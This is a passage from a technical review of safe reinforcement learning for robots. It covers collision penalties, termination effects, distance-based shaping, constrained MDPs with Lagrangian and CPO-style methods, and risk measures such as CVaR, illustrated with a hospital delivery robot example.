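Later work supports both ideas. *Trajectory First* added an initial phase that brought the robot into the rewarding part of the task, and all its policies then pressed the button despite the harsh penalty. In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot first explores freely while a second network learns to predict collisions from camera images. The collision penalty applies only after this stage, and the paper reports safer navigation without excessive caution. In *SEA-Nav* (2026), a collision becomes gradually more likely to end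 a four-legged robot's run as the robot gets better at reaching its goal.

A penalty that is harsh enough for a beginner can also become too weak for a skilled driver. *BXRL* (2026) describes a simulated motorway driver that first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million steps. It then sped up and became more likely to choose actions that led to a crash, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the penalty for collisions. This was a single training run, but it fits Knox and colleagues' claim that the penalty has to rise as driving improves.

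### How the end of a run distorts penalties

The incentive that can make a simulated humanoid fall immediately can also make a delivery robot crash. Suppose the hospital robot loses 1 point per step, earns 10 for a delivery that takes 30 steps, and loses 10 for a collision, which ends the run. The time limit is 40 steps. The table gives the returns under this reward and under two corrections.

| Behaviour | No correction | Alive bonus of 1 point per step | Remaining steps charged after a collision |
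|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver after 30 steps | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Stand still for 40 steps | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Collide at step 5 | −15 | −10 | −50 |

Without a correction, the robot earns the most reward by crashing early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that this danger gets too little attention in the literature, and suggests either an alive bonus or a penalty when the run ends. An alive bonus, like the reward for staying upright that Seo and colleagues use, works in this example, but if it exceeded 2 points per step, the robot would earn the most by standing still until time ran out. Penalizing a crashed robot for the remaining steps avoids that problem, because crashing early no longer reduces its total penalty.

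According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), standard test tasks differ in how they score the step on which a robot fails. The simulated half-cheetah loses 1 point when it fails, while the simulated ant still receives its alive bonus of 1. The four-legged robot Go1 cannot score below zero on any step, so it has no negative scores to avoid by falling. But this floor also weakens penalties, because a hard impact cannot lower the score of a step that is already at zero.

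In some recent methods, the reward and the run end at different times. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), the learning algorithm treats a collision as final, so no later reward can offset the penalty, but the simulated robot continues from where it is, which gives it more practice in difficult places. *Light-Loco-Parkour* gives a robot that tips too far an average of 100 more steps to recover its balance before the run ends.

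A fixed time limit can distort behaviour even without a collision. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a legged robot for being at its target at the end of the run and penalised effort along the way. Because of discounting, the robot learned to wait and then sprint. The designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. They also had to stop the robot from lunging at the target at the last moment, because the lunge would have made a real robot crash.

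### Penalties that grow near an obstacle

A one-off collision penalty gives a near miss the same score as a wide berth. If time also costs points, the best policy passes as close to the obstacle as it can. A distance-based penalty starts before contact. Haque and colleagues use

r = −β Σ 1[d(xᵢ) < dmin] / (d(xᵢ) + ε),

where d(xᵢ) is the distance from point i on the robot's tool to the nearest obstacle. The bracket equals 1 when that distance is below the safety margin, dmin, and 0 otherwise. β sets the size of the penalty, and ε prevents division by zero. With illustrative values of β = 1, dmin = 10 cm and ε = 1 cm, and with distances in centimetres, a point 9 cm away costs 0.1, a point 1 cm away costs 0.5 and contact costs 1.

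In 100 simulated runs of the conveyor task, Haque and colleagues' full method collided in 1% and succeeded in 98%. Without its distance-based rewards, which also included a bonus for moving away from obstacles, it collided in 7% and succeeded in 90%. On the real arm, the full method collided once in ten trials and the version without those rewards collided three times, but this is too few trials to establish a difference. Haque and colleagues state that the penalty does not formally guarantee safety.

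Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested whether a larger one-off penalty would have the same effect. A simulated arm had to reach a target past two pillars that it could not sense. Hao trained it with pillars of 30 mm radius and tested it with pillars of up to 55 mm.

| Penalties in the reward | Clearance in training | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
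|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 0.2 per step | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision, 5 per step | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision, 10 per step | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision, 0.2 per step, plus distance | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the collision penalty 50 times larger added little clearance, while the distance penalty produced a wide margin but made the path about 19% longer. The margin made no significant difference until the pillars grew, so its benefit was protection against conditions that differed from training. Hao did not vary the pillars' size in training. Doing so might have made a margin worthwhile even with a one-off collision penalty.

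The distance penalty also helped the arm learn from near misses, which are more common than collisions. With the penalty, collisions stopped at least eight times sooner in training. In Hao's early trials, a collision ended the run, and without the distance penalty the arm ended up colliding every time. Hao does not explain why, but every step lowered the score, so the arm may have scored higher by crashing early. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars, so the collision rates do not apply to a physical arm.

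Distance penalties are a kind of reward shaping, which adds points for behaviour that usually helps, to guide learning. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed and warn that it can work against the real goal. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Rewards for progress can also let a robot collect the same points repeatedly by driving in circles.

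Potential-based shaping closes this loophole. The designer gives every state a score, Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Without discounting, these additions cancel out when the robot circles back to the same state, and even with discounting the best policy stays the same. Hao's distance penalty lacks this property by design, because it is meant to replace the best policy with one that keeps further away. The designer therefore has to choose its size as carefully as that of the collision penalty. When Hao doubled the distance penalty's weight, 3 of 10 training runs failed to learn to reach the target.

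A distance penalty that applies at every step can also encourage a robot to hurry. A hospital robot that passes a bed at 0.1 metres per second spends ten times as long beside it as one moving at 1 metre per second, so it loses ten times as many points, even though it is much less likely to hurt anyone. Some driving rewards take speed into account. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties based on the time left before a collision. For a robot heading towards the bed from half a metre away, that would be five seconds at the lower speed and half a second at the higher one. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) combines a collision penalty with risk terms that depend on how nearby vehicles are moving.

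## Setting a limit on failure instead of a price

A penalty weight puts a price on a collision. A designer can instead state how many collisions are acceptable and let training work out the price. The robot then receives two numbers at each step: a reward, r, for its task, and a cost signal, c, for unsafe events. The standard form of this problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds the cost signal and a limit, d, to the usual states, actions and rewards, and asks for the policy π that maximises the expected return, J(π), while keeping the expected cost within the limit:

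Jc(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

For the hospital delivery robot, let a collision cost 1 and a safe trip 0, and set the limit at 1 collision in 10,000 trips. At 200 trips a day, that accepts a collision about every 50 days. The fast route alone breaks the limit, and the slow route is ten times safer than the limit requires. A policy that takes the fast route with probability p meets the limit if

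0.001p + 0.00001(1 − p) ≤ 0.0001,

which gives p ≤ 1/11. The best policy takes the fast route on 1 trip in 11, chosen at random, and earns 8.18 points per trip on average, compared with 8 for always taking the slow route.

### How training finds the price

Most methods combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(Jc(π) − d).

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. The number λ, which cannot be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the policy with the highest L is the one that would win under an ordinary penalty weight of λ. The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight that training adjusts:

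1. Improve the policy using the current λ.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Jc − d)), which raises it if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under.
4. Repeat.

The learning rate η sets the size of each change. For the hospital robot,

L = 8 + 0.00009λ + p(2 − 0.00099λ).

If λ is below about 2,020, the last bracket is positive and the robot should always take the fast route, while above 2,020 it should always take the slow one. The two routes tie only at 2,020, so the multiplier settles at the same break-even penalty as before. But a fixed penalty of 2,020 could not select the 1-in-11 mixture, because every mixture scores the same at that value.

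This tie makes training unstable. Suppose η is 100,000, λ starts at 0 and the robot always takes the better route for the current λ. An update on the fast route adds 90 points to λ, and an update on the slow route subtracts 9. The robot takes the fast route for the first 23 updates, then settles into a cycle of one update on the fast route and ten on the slow route. Averaged over a cycle, the robot uses the two routes in the right proportions, but an engineer who stopped training at the wrong moment would deploy a robot that always takes the fast route and collides at ten times the permitted rate.

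Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the usual multiplier update oscillates and overshoots in practice too, so policies violate the limit during training. That update responds only to the accumulated excess over the limit. They added terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that Lagrangian methods are also sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more general controller for the multiplier that reduces oscillation, but tests it only in simulation.

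Rare events also make the second step difficult. If the hospital robot collided at exactly the permitted rate, a batch of 4,096 simulated trips would have a 66% chance of containing no collisions. The multiplier would therefore fall in about two of every three updates, even though the policy was already at the collision limit.

### What an average limit permits

Under the best mixed policy, the fast route accounts for 9% of trips and 91% of collisions. Mixing the routes doesn't make a fast trip any less dangerous, but the policy stays within the limit because the safer trips on the slow route bring down the average. A hospital might reasonably prefer to give up 0.18 points per trip and always use the slow route.

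An average limit also treats uncertainty about the collision rate as if it were chance. Suppose again that the fast corridor is equally likely to be harmless or to cause a collision on 1 trip in 500. The mixed policy still meets the limit on average, but its true collision rate is either about 1 in 110,000 trips or about 1 in 5,200. The higher rate is nearly twice the hospital's limit.

### Four limits that are easily confused

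A hospital trip involves one decision, but a walking robot makes hundreds in each run, so it matters what the limit counts. For example, two humanoids might each act 50 times a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps per run. Robot A falls in 1 run in 100 and then spends 50 steps on the floor. Robot B dips below a safe height for one step in half of its runs. In this example, the unsafe steps are spread evenly over the ten seconds.

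| Type of limit | What it restricts | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Average number of unsafe steps per run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance constraint | Probability of any unsafe step during a run | 1% | 50% |
| Limit at every step | Probability of being unsafe at each step | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Limit during training | Any of the above, for every policy along the way | Depends on earlier policies | Depends on earlier policies |

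Only the chance constraint distinguishes between the two robots, and it favours the one that falls over. None of these limits accounts for how much harm an unsafe step does unless the designer includes that harm in the cost signal.

A limit on expected total cost can still guarantee a chance constraint. Let Uₜ be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound. So

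P(any unsafe step) ≤ P(U₀ = 1) + P(U₁ = 1) + … = E[U₀ + U₁ + …].

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps. If it is at most 0.1, then at most 10% of runs contain an unsafe step.

Meeting the chance constraint does not guarantee meeting the cumulative limit, however. Robot A easily meets a 10% chance constraint, but its average of 0.5 unsafe steps per run is five times the limit of 0.1. To meet that limit, it could fall in at most 1 run in 500. The cumulative limit is therefore stricter than necessary when unsafe steps come in clusters, as they do after a fall.

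*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) extends this argument to discounted costs. Discounting weakens the guarantee because an unsafe step late in the run hardly counts. The bound on the probability of an unsafe run grows from δ to δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the run. For 500 steps and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, κ is about 30, so a target of 10% gives a bound of about 300%, which guarantees nothing. The paper notes that a tighter limit restores the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious. In this example, the limit would have to be about 30 times tighter.

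A designer could impose the chance constraint directly, with a cost of 1 for any run that contains an unsafe step. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, explain why this is hard to train: the signal is very sparse, and estimates become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks. Limits on conditional value-at-risk have the same difficulty. Their alternative uses only the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of a run's total cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution and any positive k,

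P(cost ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

In three simulated test environments, only this method reliably stayed within the limit during training. However, it requires a large safety margin. To keep the probability of exceeding the limit to 1 in 10,000, the average cost must be about 100 standard deviations below the limit. Fewer than four would be enough if the costs followed a normal distribution.

### Keeping to the limit during training

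A limit that holds throughout training matters most when the robot learns on hardware. Lagrangian methods don't provide one, since the multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update. It uses data from the current policy to estimate the return and cost of similar policies, then picks the one with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If none of them qualifies, it takes a step that reduces cost.

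CPO's worst-case bound on how far one update can exceed the limit is loose. It equals the largest expected cost advantage multiplied by √(2s)γ/(1 − γ)², where s is the permitted change in the policy. Mestres and colleagues tested CPO with s = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the multiplier 1,400. Tangri and Calliess add that the bound does not account for errors in estimating costs and advantages.

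Mestres and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology, use a different update, called RSGF-RL. Write θ for the policy's parameters, V₀ for the negative of its expected return, and V₁ for its expected cost minus the limit, so that a safe policy has V₁ ≤ 0. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Each update finds the step ξ that minimises

½‖ξ + ∇V₀‖²

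subject to

αV₁ + ∇V₁·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and then moves the parameters from θ to θ + hξ, where h is the step size.

The algorithm considers only steps that pass a safety test and picks the one closest to the step that would improve return fastest. The test adds up the policy's current position relative to the limit, the predicted change in cost, and an allowance for the greater uncertainty of large steps. When the policy is well inside the limit, V₁ is negative and the cost has room to rise, but when the policy is over the limit, the step must lower the cost. If no step passes, the algorithm works only on reducing cost.

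In practice, RSGF-RL uses PPO to compute a step. If the step passes the test, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it uses the closest step that passes. Unlike a Lagrangian method, RSGF-RL doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next, so no multiplier can build up and overshoot.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy that starts within the limit will, with high probability, exceed it by no more than a margin throughout training. If it starts outside the limit, the excess shrinks towards that margin. The margin depends on the bias in the estimates and on the number of runs per update.

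### A humanoid and a drone

Policies trained in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone then ran on the real robots without further training.

| Task | Limit | Simulated result compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| G1 walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, tilt within about 20° sideways and 29° forwards or backwards, centre of pressure within the area the feet support | Far fewer violations, similar final reward |
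| G1 squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | Respected the limit, which PPO did not |
| G1 crawling | Body and head no higher than 0.2 m | Respected the limit, which PPO did not |
| Crazyflie flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | Fewer violations, comparable return |

Only the squatting experiment compared RSGF-RL with other methods that account for safety. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and performed the task better. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjustable multiplier, and performed about equally well. But ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty matched RSGF-RL in both safety and performance. This is unsurprising, since a Lagrangian method also searches for a suitable penalty weight. Mestres and colleagues object that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that it is unclear how to choose it in advance.

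Their drone experiment illustrates the difficulty. The drone flew to a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others headed straight for the drone. The PPO version lost points for entering an obstacle's safety margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for colliding. It still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have helped.

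RSGF-RL has no penalty weight, but it has other settings. The RSGF-RL paper reports that these needed little tuning for the drone. Even so, α was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid, a 5,000-fold difference. Even with the limit on failure, the walking reward still has 19 weighted terms, two of which encourage the robot to stay upright and at the right height.

On hardware, the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed in its arena. The paper does not report the number of hardware trials or violations, so the evidence that violations are rare comes from simulation. The experiments also made no practical use of safety during training, because a simulated robot harms nobody when it breaks a limit.

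Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all of the theory's assumptions. The step sizes and the number of runs per update fall outside the required ranges, and they have no tight bounds on the bias in their estimates. The number of runs is probably far too small, because the required number grows with the number of network parameters, and the squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. Each update used 4,096 simulated robots for about half a second each. Mestres and colleagues also trained with a discounted cumulative limit because the chance constraint tended to stall learning. The experiments therefore support RSGF-RL as a practical method, but its guarantee does not apply to them.

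### Limits on walking robots

Many designers of walking robots first turned to constraints to avoid tuning rewards. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. Their reward had three terms, for following commands, saving torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints handled everything else, including joint ranges, unwanted contact, body height, foot slip and gait.

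They enforced most of these constraints by adding a term, log(d − Jc)/t, to the objective for each one, where t sets how sharply the term acts. The logarithm falls steeply as the cost Jc approaches the limit d, but the term has almost no effect when the cost is well below it.

They retuned only one reward coefficient for each robot, the one for torque, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03 before a correction for the robot's mass. They also adjusted several limits to suit each robot's size, which they considered more intuitive than tuning coefficients because a limit on foot height, for example, is in metres. When they moved a conventional 12-term reward from their Raibo robot to the heavier ANYmal C without retuning, the robot followed commands poorly, whereas their constrained version transferred well.

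Kim and colleagues compared penalties with limits on a simulated robot that touched the ground with its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. Correcting these faults took nine rounds of training with penalties and three with limits. One slip penalty was so large that it reduced the robot's score for speed from 0.96 to 0.78. This is a single example by the method's own designers, who mostly changed the penalties by factors of 100, so a more experienced tuner might have needed fewer rounds with penalties.

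Two of the robots also walked outdoors. In 25 minutes of data from Raibo, the recorded costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, against limits of 2.5%. The robot's sensors could not directly measure whether it met the other constraints, including the one on unwanted contact.

Kim and colleagues call these limits probabilistic, but they apply to the average time step, not the whole run. A robot exactly at the 2.5% contact limit could spend 1.5 seconds of every minute scraping its body along the ground. In simulation, the trained robots stayed below the limit, at 0.2% to 0.8%.

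Later designs handle limits in other ways. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) treats violations as reasons to end a run, and applies this to the two-legged Bolt robot. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) allows different limits in training and in use. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the reward weights but adjusts them automatically during learning to keep the robot within set thresholds. It also notes that no constrained method had yet guaranteed near-zero violations during learning.

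In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a Lagrangian method to BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid, with limits on energy use and asymmetry. They first tried energy penalties spanning three orders of magnitude. Small penalties saved little energy, and large ones made the robot fall. With a limit of 60 joules per 24-second run, the multiplier reached a workable balance at three learning rates spanning a factor of 100. On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the motors used 1.7 watts on average, compared with 3.9 for PPO with an energy penalty.

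### Are limits easier to specify than weights?

A limit has an advantage over a fixed penalty when the designer's estimates are wrong. If the hospital's fast route turned out to be half as dangerous as expected, the designer could leave the limit at 1 in 10,000, and training would find the new break-even penalty. A hospital manager can also discuss a limit of one collision every 50 days more easily than a penalty of 2,020 points.

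But someone still has to choose a limit that the robot can meet. Huang and colleagues found theirs by starting from the 100 joules that PPO used and training with five different limits. Kim and colleagues set some limits from training logs, and chose Atlas's hip range after watching videos of the robot. If the hospital's slow route caused a collision on 1 trip in 1,100, no mixture of routes could meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. The multiplier would then keep rising, whereas with a fixed penalty there is always a best policy, though it may not be acceptable.

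Adding more limits can also make learning harder. When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, the simulated humanoid stayed up for less time. The self-collision limit mattered most for the robot's safety but was the hardest to train, and none of the three methods they tried with five limits brought the self-collision cost under control. They suggest that the critic could not easily predict self-collisions from joint angles, and that this cost was too small beside the others to influence learning much. Energy use, by contrast, gives a reading at every step.

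*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with falls. It trains several critics that each predict both future reward and future safety. Where the critics disagree, cautious methods usually lower both predictions. That is too pessimistic if critics that underrate safety tend to overrate reward, because both predictions are then unlikely to be too high together. COP-Q first sets how much to lower the safety prediction, then uses this correlation to lower the reward prediction by less.

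In simulation, a humanoid robot trained with COP-Q fell in 31 of 1,000 test runs, compared with 912 to 970 for three alternative methods. The methods differed little on a four-legged robot. When the safety signal recorded only whether the humanoid was upright, COP-Q lost its advantage and training became unstable, so Li and colleagues included forward speed in the signal for the main experiment. A robot that falls does stop moving forward, but rewarding speed could also encourage a robot to hurry past a patient.

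Mestres and colleagues also reshaped their cost signal. The simplest version gives every safe step the same small credit against the limit, but their credit shrinks to zero as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region, much like a penalty that grows near an obstacle.

The objection that a cost signal is as hard to design as a reward is largely right for rare, all-or-nothing events, but weaker for quantities a robot can measure continuously, such as energy, height or joint angle. Most successes on real walking robots involve these continuous quantities.

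Sensor errors can do more damage under a limit than under a penalty. If the hospital robot's bumper misses half of all collisions, a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 means the true rate is 2 in 10,000. False alarms are worse, because at 1 false alarm in 200 trips, both routes appear to have at least 50 times the allowed collision rate, and no choice of route can satisfy the limit. Under a penalty, the same alarms leave the ranking of the routes unchanged. Engineers could subtract the false-alarm rate from the measured cost, but a 2% error in their estimate of that rate would be as large as the limit.

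## Scoring a policy by its worst runs

Expected return and expected cost are averages over all runs. A designer can instead keep the same reward and average over only the worst runs. The usual measures for this come from finance. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, switched its market risk guidelines from value-at-risk to conditional value-at-risk, and robotics has moved in the same direction.

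### Value-at-risk, CVaR and distortion measures

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the best return among the worst fraction α of runs. With C = 100, the hospital robot's fast trip returns 10 points, or −90 after a collision, and its slow trip returns 8, or −92 after a collision. Only 0.1% of fast trips end in a collision, so collisions don't affect the VaR at 1%, which is 10 for the fast route and 8 for the slow one.

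VaR also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two robots whose costs have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. One robot's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the other's are 1, 1.99 and 10,000,000,000. VaR at 30% equals the middle cost, so it ranks the second robot as safer.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the whole tail. In the worst 1% of fast trips, one in ten is a collision, so the CVaR is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. In the worst 1% of slow trips, one in 1,000 is a collision, which gives 7.9. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey, define CVaR by a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev. For returns, it reads

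CVaRα(G) = max over z of { z − E[max(0, z − G)] / α }.

Here z is a trial threshold, and the VaR is a value of z that maximizes the formula. For the fast route, z is 10. One trip in 1,000 falls short of 10 by 100 points, so the average shortfall is 0.1. Dividing that by 0.01 gives 10, and subtracting the result from z gives 0 again. The formula is useful when many runs have the same return. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all returns no higher than the VaR, but every fast trip returns 10 or less, so the shorthand would average every trip and give 9.9.

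A distortion measure is more general. Let F(x) be the probability that a run returns x or less. The designer chooses a function g that rises from 0 to 1, replaces F(x) with g(F(x)), and takes the average under the new probabilities. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) gives the formal definition. CVaR uses

g(τ) = min(τ/α, 1),

while Wang's measure, which comes from insurance pricing, uses

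g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary average. A positive β gives bad outcomes more weight and a negative β gives them less. CVaR gives no weight to runs outside the tail, whereas Wang's measure gives every run some weight. With β = 1, it treats a collision risk of 1 in 1,000 as about 1 in 55, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 as about 1 in 1,800.

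### The hospital robot's choice

The table scores both routes with the same reward and the same collision penalty of 100 points.

| Measure | Fast route | Slow route | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.9 | 7.999 | Fast |
| VaR at 1% | 10 | 8 | Fast |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 8.0 | 7.98 | Fast |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0 | 7.9 | Slow |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | −90 | −2 | Slow |
| CVaR, worst 1 in a million | −90 | −92 | Fast |
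| Wang, β = 1 | 8.17 | 7.95 | Fast |
| Wang, β = 1.5 | 4.41 | 7.72 | Slow |

If a route earns R points and causes a collision with a probability q that is smaller than α, its CVaR is

R − (C/α)q.

This is the expected return with a penalty of C/α in place of C. Scoring the worst 1% of trips therefore has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times larger, or 10,000 points, well above the break-even value of about 2,020. Scoring the worst 5% gives an effective penalty of 2,000, just too low.

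The formula stops applying when the tail is narrower than the collision rate, because every run in the tail is then a collision and further collisions can't lower the score. Over the worst one in a million trips, both routes' tails contain only collisions, and the fast route scores higher because its crashed trips return 2 points more. The slow route scores higher only for tails between about 1 in 98,000 and 1 in 20, so narrowing the tail does not always make the robot more cautious.

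### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit money to cover costs the robot may incur. A risk measure calculates the size of the deposit from the possible costs and their probabilities. They propose six axioms for risk measures.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit |
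| Translation invariance | A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit |

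The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six conditions. Any other measure that satisfies them is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels. Wang's measure satisfies them if β is zero or more, but a negative β, which makes a robot bolder, violates subadditivity.

The mean cost plus the variance is a popular measure, but it breaks monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone consider two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, yet it scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, while the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. A robot that minimised this measure would choose the second controller, because raising the lowest cost reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean.

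Value at risk (VaR) is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two robots each have an independent 0.7% chance of a collision per day. At the 1% level, each robot's VaR is zero, but the pair has about a 1.4% chance of at least one collision, so their combined VaR is positive.

The axioms fit decisions about whole trips better than the control of a robot's body. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid that incurs one cost for leaning and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what adding up separate deposits would mean.

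The axioms also leave many measures to choose from, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) notes that there is no consensus on an ideal one. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from people's choices. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this approach, first inferring a decision-maker's preferred distortion function and then training a policy with it.

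### The dispute over risk measures

Expected-utility theory holds that a rational decision-maker gives every outcome a number for how good or bad it is, and then maximises the average. On this view, the designer should express caution through those numbers. If a collision is as bad as losing 10,000 points, the designer should subtract 10,000 points for it. Scoring the worst 1% of trips with C = 100 leads to the same choice, but it hides how bad the designer considers a collision.

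The average also has a practical advantage: multiplying it by the number of trips gives the total. The hospital's robots make 73,000 trips a year, so the yearly total is 73,000 times the average per trip. Tail measures lack this property, so how they rank policies can depend on what the designer counts as a run. Suppose the hospital scored whole days of 200 trips instead of single trips. Over the worst 1% of days, the fast route would have about 2.1 collisions a day and return 1,788 points, while the slow route would have 0.2 and return 1,580. The fast route would now score higher, although the reward, the collision rates and the 1% level are unchanged.

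Majumdar and Pavone reply that shaping the costs to produce caution easily becomes "cost function hacking" and can lead to irrational behaviour. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car's average behaviour is not to crash. This question is a little unfair to expected utility, which averages costs rather than behaviour. If the cost function penalised a death heavily enough, a car that rarely crashed could still have a very high average cost. They also cite experiments in which people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, contrary to expected utility theory, but these experiments don't show how a hospital should choose.

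The better argument for risk measures is that real rewards don't measure harm accurately. None of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested required a car to be safer than a drunk teenage driver. If penalties are usually too small, multiplying their effect adjusts the score in the right direction. The designer's estimates of collision rates may also be wrong. CVaR at 1% allows for this because it equals the average return under the worst probabilities that make no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the designer estimated.

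But the size of the correction is arbitrary. With C = 100, the robot stays on the fast route under a 5% tail but switches to the slow one under a 1% tail, so the designer has to choose α as carefully as C. A risk measure also cannot account for a harm that the reward leaves out. In Tallinn, a penalty for contact with the robot would have been zero even though bus passengers were injured.

CVaR also treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike. If the fast corridor is equally likely to be harmless or twice as dangerous as estimated, the CVaR is still 0.

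For a single decision with one kind of accident, CVaR only changes the penalty, as proponents of expected utility argue. The case for risk measures is stronger when outcomes vary in many ways that nobody has assigned penalties to, as they do for a walking robot. The policy can also take a risk level as an input, so an operator can make the robot more cautious without retraining it.

### Training with a distributional critic

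An ordinary critic predicts only the average return from each state, which is not enough to calculate a tail. A distributional critic predicts the whole spread, usually as a list of quantiles. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, added such a critic to PPO. Their method, DPPO, works as follows:

1. Run the policy in many simulated robots, giving each a random risk setting β as part of its input.
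2. For each state s, have the critic predict N possible returns, θ₁ to θ_N, from worst to best. Each stands for an equal share of the probability.
3. Train the critic to match a target spread, built from the rewards the robot received and the discounted spread predicted for later states.
4. Combine the predictions into one risk-adjusted value,
   V(s) = Σ [g(k/N) − g((k − 1)/N)] θₖ(s).
5. Use this value in place of the average when estimating advantages, which are built from terms of the form r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state.
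6. Update the policy with PPO's usual clipped objective.

An illustrative critic with five quantiles shows how the fourth step works.

| Predicted return | Weight in the average | Weight in CVaR at 40% | Weight in Wang, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 20% | 50% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 20.9% |
| 8 | 20% | 0 | 12.3% |
| 9 | 20% | 0 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 0 | 3.3% |
| **Value of the state** | **2.2** | **−8** | **−8.5** |

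An action that leads to this state now looks much worse than it would under the average, so PPO makes it less probable.

Many distributional critics learn by minimising a quantile loss. For the 1% quantile, this loss penalises a prediction one point too high 99 times as much as one that is one point too low, so the prediction settles where 1% of returns fall below it. Schneider and colleagues instead minimise a distance between the predicted and target distributions of returns.

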